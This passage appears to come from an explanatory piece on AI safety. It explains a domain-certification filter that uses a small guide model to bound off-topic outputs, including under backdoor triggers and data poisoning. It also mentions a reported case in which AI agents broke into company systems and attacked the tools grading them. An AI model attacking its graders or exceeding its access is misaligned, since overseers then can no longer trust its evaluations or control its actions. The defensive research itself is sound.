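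A system can also attack its grader. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into company systems and targeted the automated tools that evaluate their performance.

### Bounding off-topic text directly

Another approach is to leave the training alone and filter what the model releases. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for systems with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. They train a second, much smaller model, the guide, only on text about the permitted topic. The large model proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and the filter releases it only if

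L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

L(y | x) is the probability that the large model gives the answer, G(y) is the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing the prompt, N is the number of tokens in the answer, and k sets how strict the filter is. If the filter rejects an answer, the large model tries again, up to T times, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost at once. In any one attempt, the system releases y with probability at most L(y | x), and only if L(y | x) is no more than 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts,

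probability of releasing y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 1/256 on average. The bound is then 2^(100 − 160) = 2^(−60), or about one in a billion billion. If the answer is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2^40, which is above one and so restricts nothing.

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that contains an unknown trigger. It also holds regardless of how the large model was trained, even with corrupted rewards, a shared faulty grader or poisoned pretraining text. The bounds that compare a trained policy with its reference model are similar, but the one based on clipped rewards holds only if training reaches the ideal policy, while the filter checks each answer before release.

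In the medical test, the large model was Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million. With the filter set to reject 10% of good answers, the bound was below one in ten billion for at least 95% of the off-topic answers in the test set. The large model alone scored 73.4% on a standard set of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when the filter had to keep the bound below one in 100,000 for every off-topic test answer, and to 47.7% when the limit was one in ten billion.

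The bound applies to one exact text at a time, and Emde and colleagues do not bound the total probability of all off-topic texts. That total could be high even if each text is extremely unlikely, because there are so many of them. The guide also cannot detect harm within the permitted topic. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax assistant's filter may release "Once a year" in reply to a question about how often to shower, because it is a good answer about filing returns. If a guide is trained on cleaning advice, "bleach" and "ammonia" appear often in its training data, and it may assign a sentence that recommends mixing them almost as high a probability as one that warns against it.

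The guide has to be clean, which is easier to ensure than for the large model because the guide learns from far less text, about 200,000 questions and answers in the medical test. But the researchers also fine-tuned the guide on the large model's own answers, so any corruption in the large model could pass into the guide.

A developer could protect the guide by replacing it with several guides that vote. Suppose 20 guides train on separate shards of clean data, and the filter releases an answer only if at least ten accept it. An attacker who alters nine records can affect at most nine guides, so at least one guide that accepted any released answer is clean. The bound therefore still holds if G(y) is replaced by the highest probability that any clean guide gives the answer. Twenty guides of the size used in the medical test have 3.7 billion parameters in total, less than half as many as the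 model they check.
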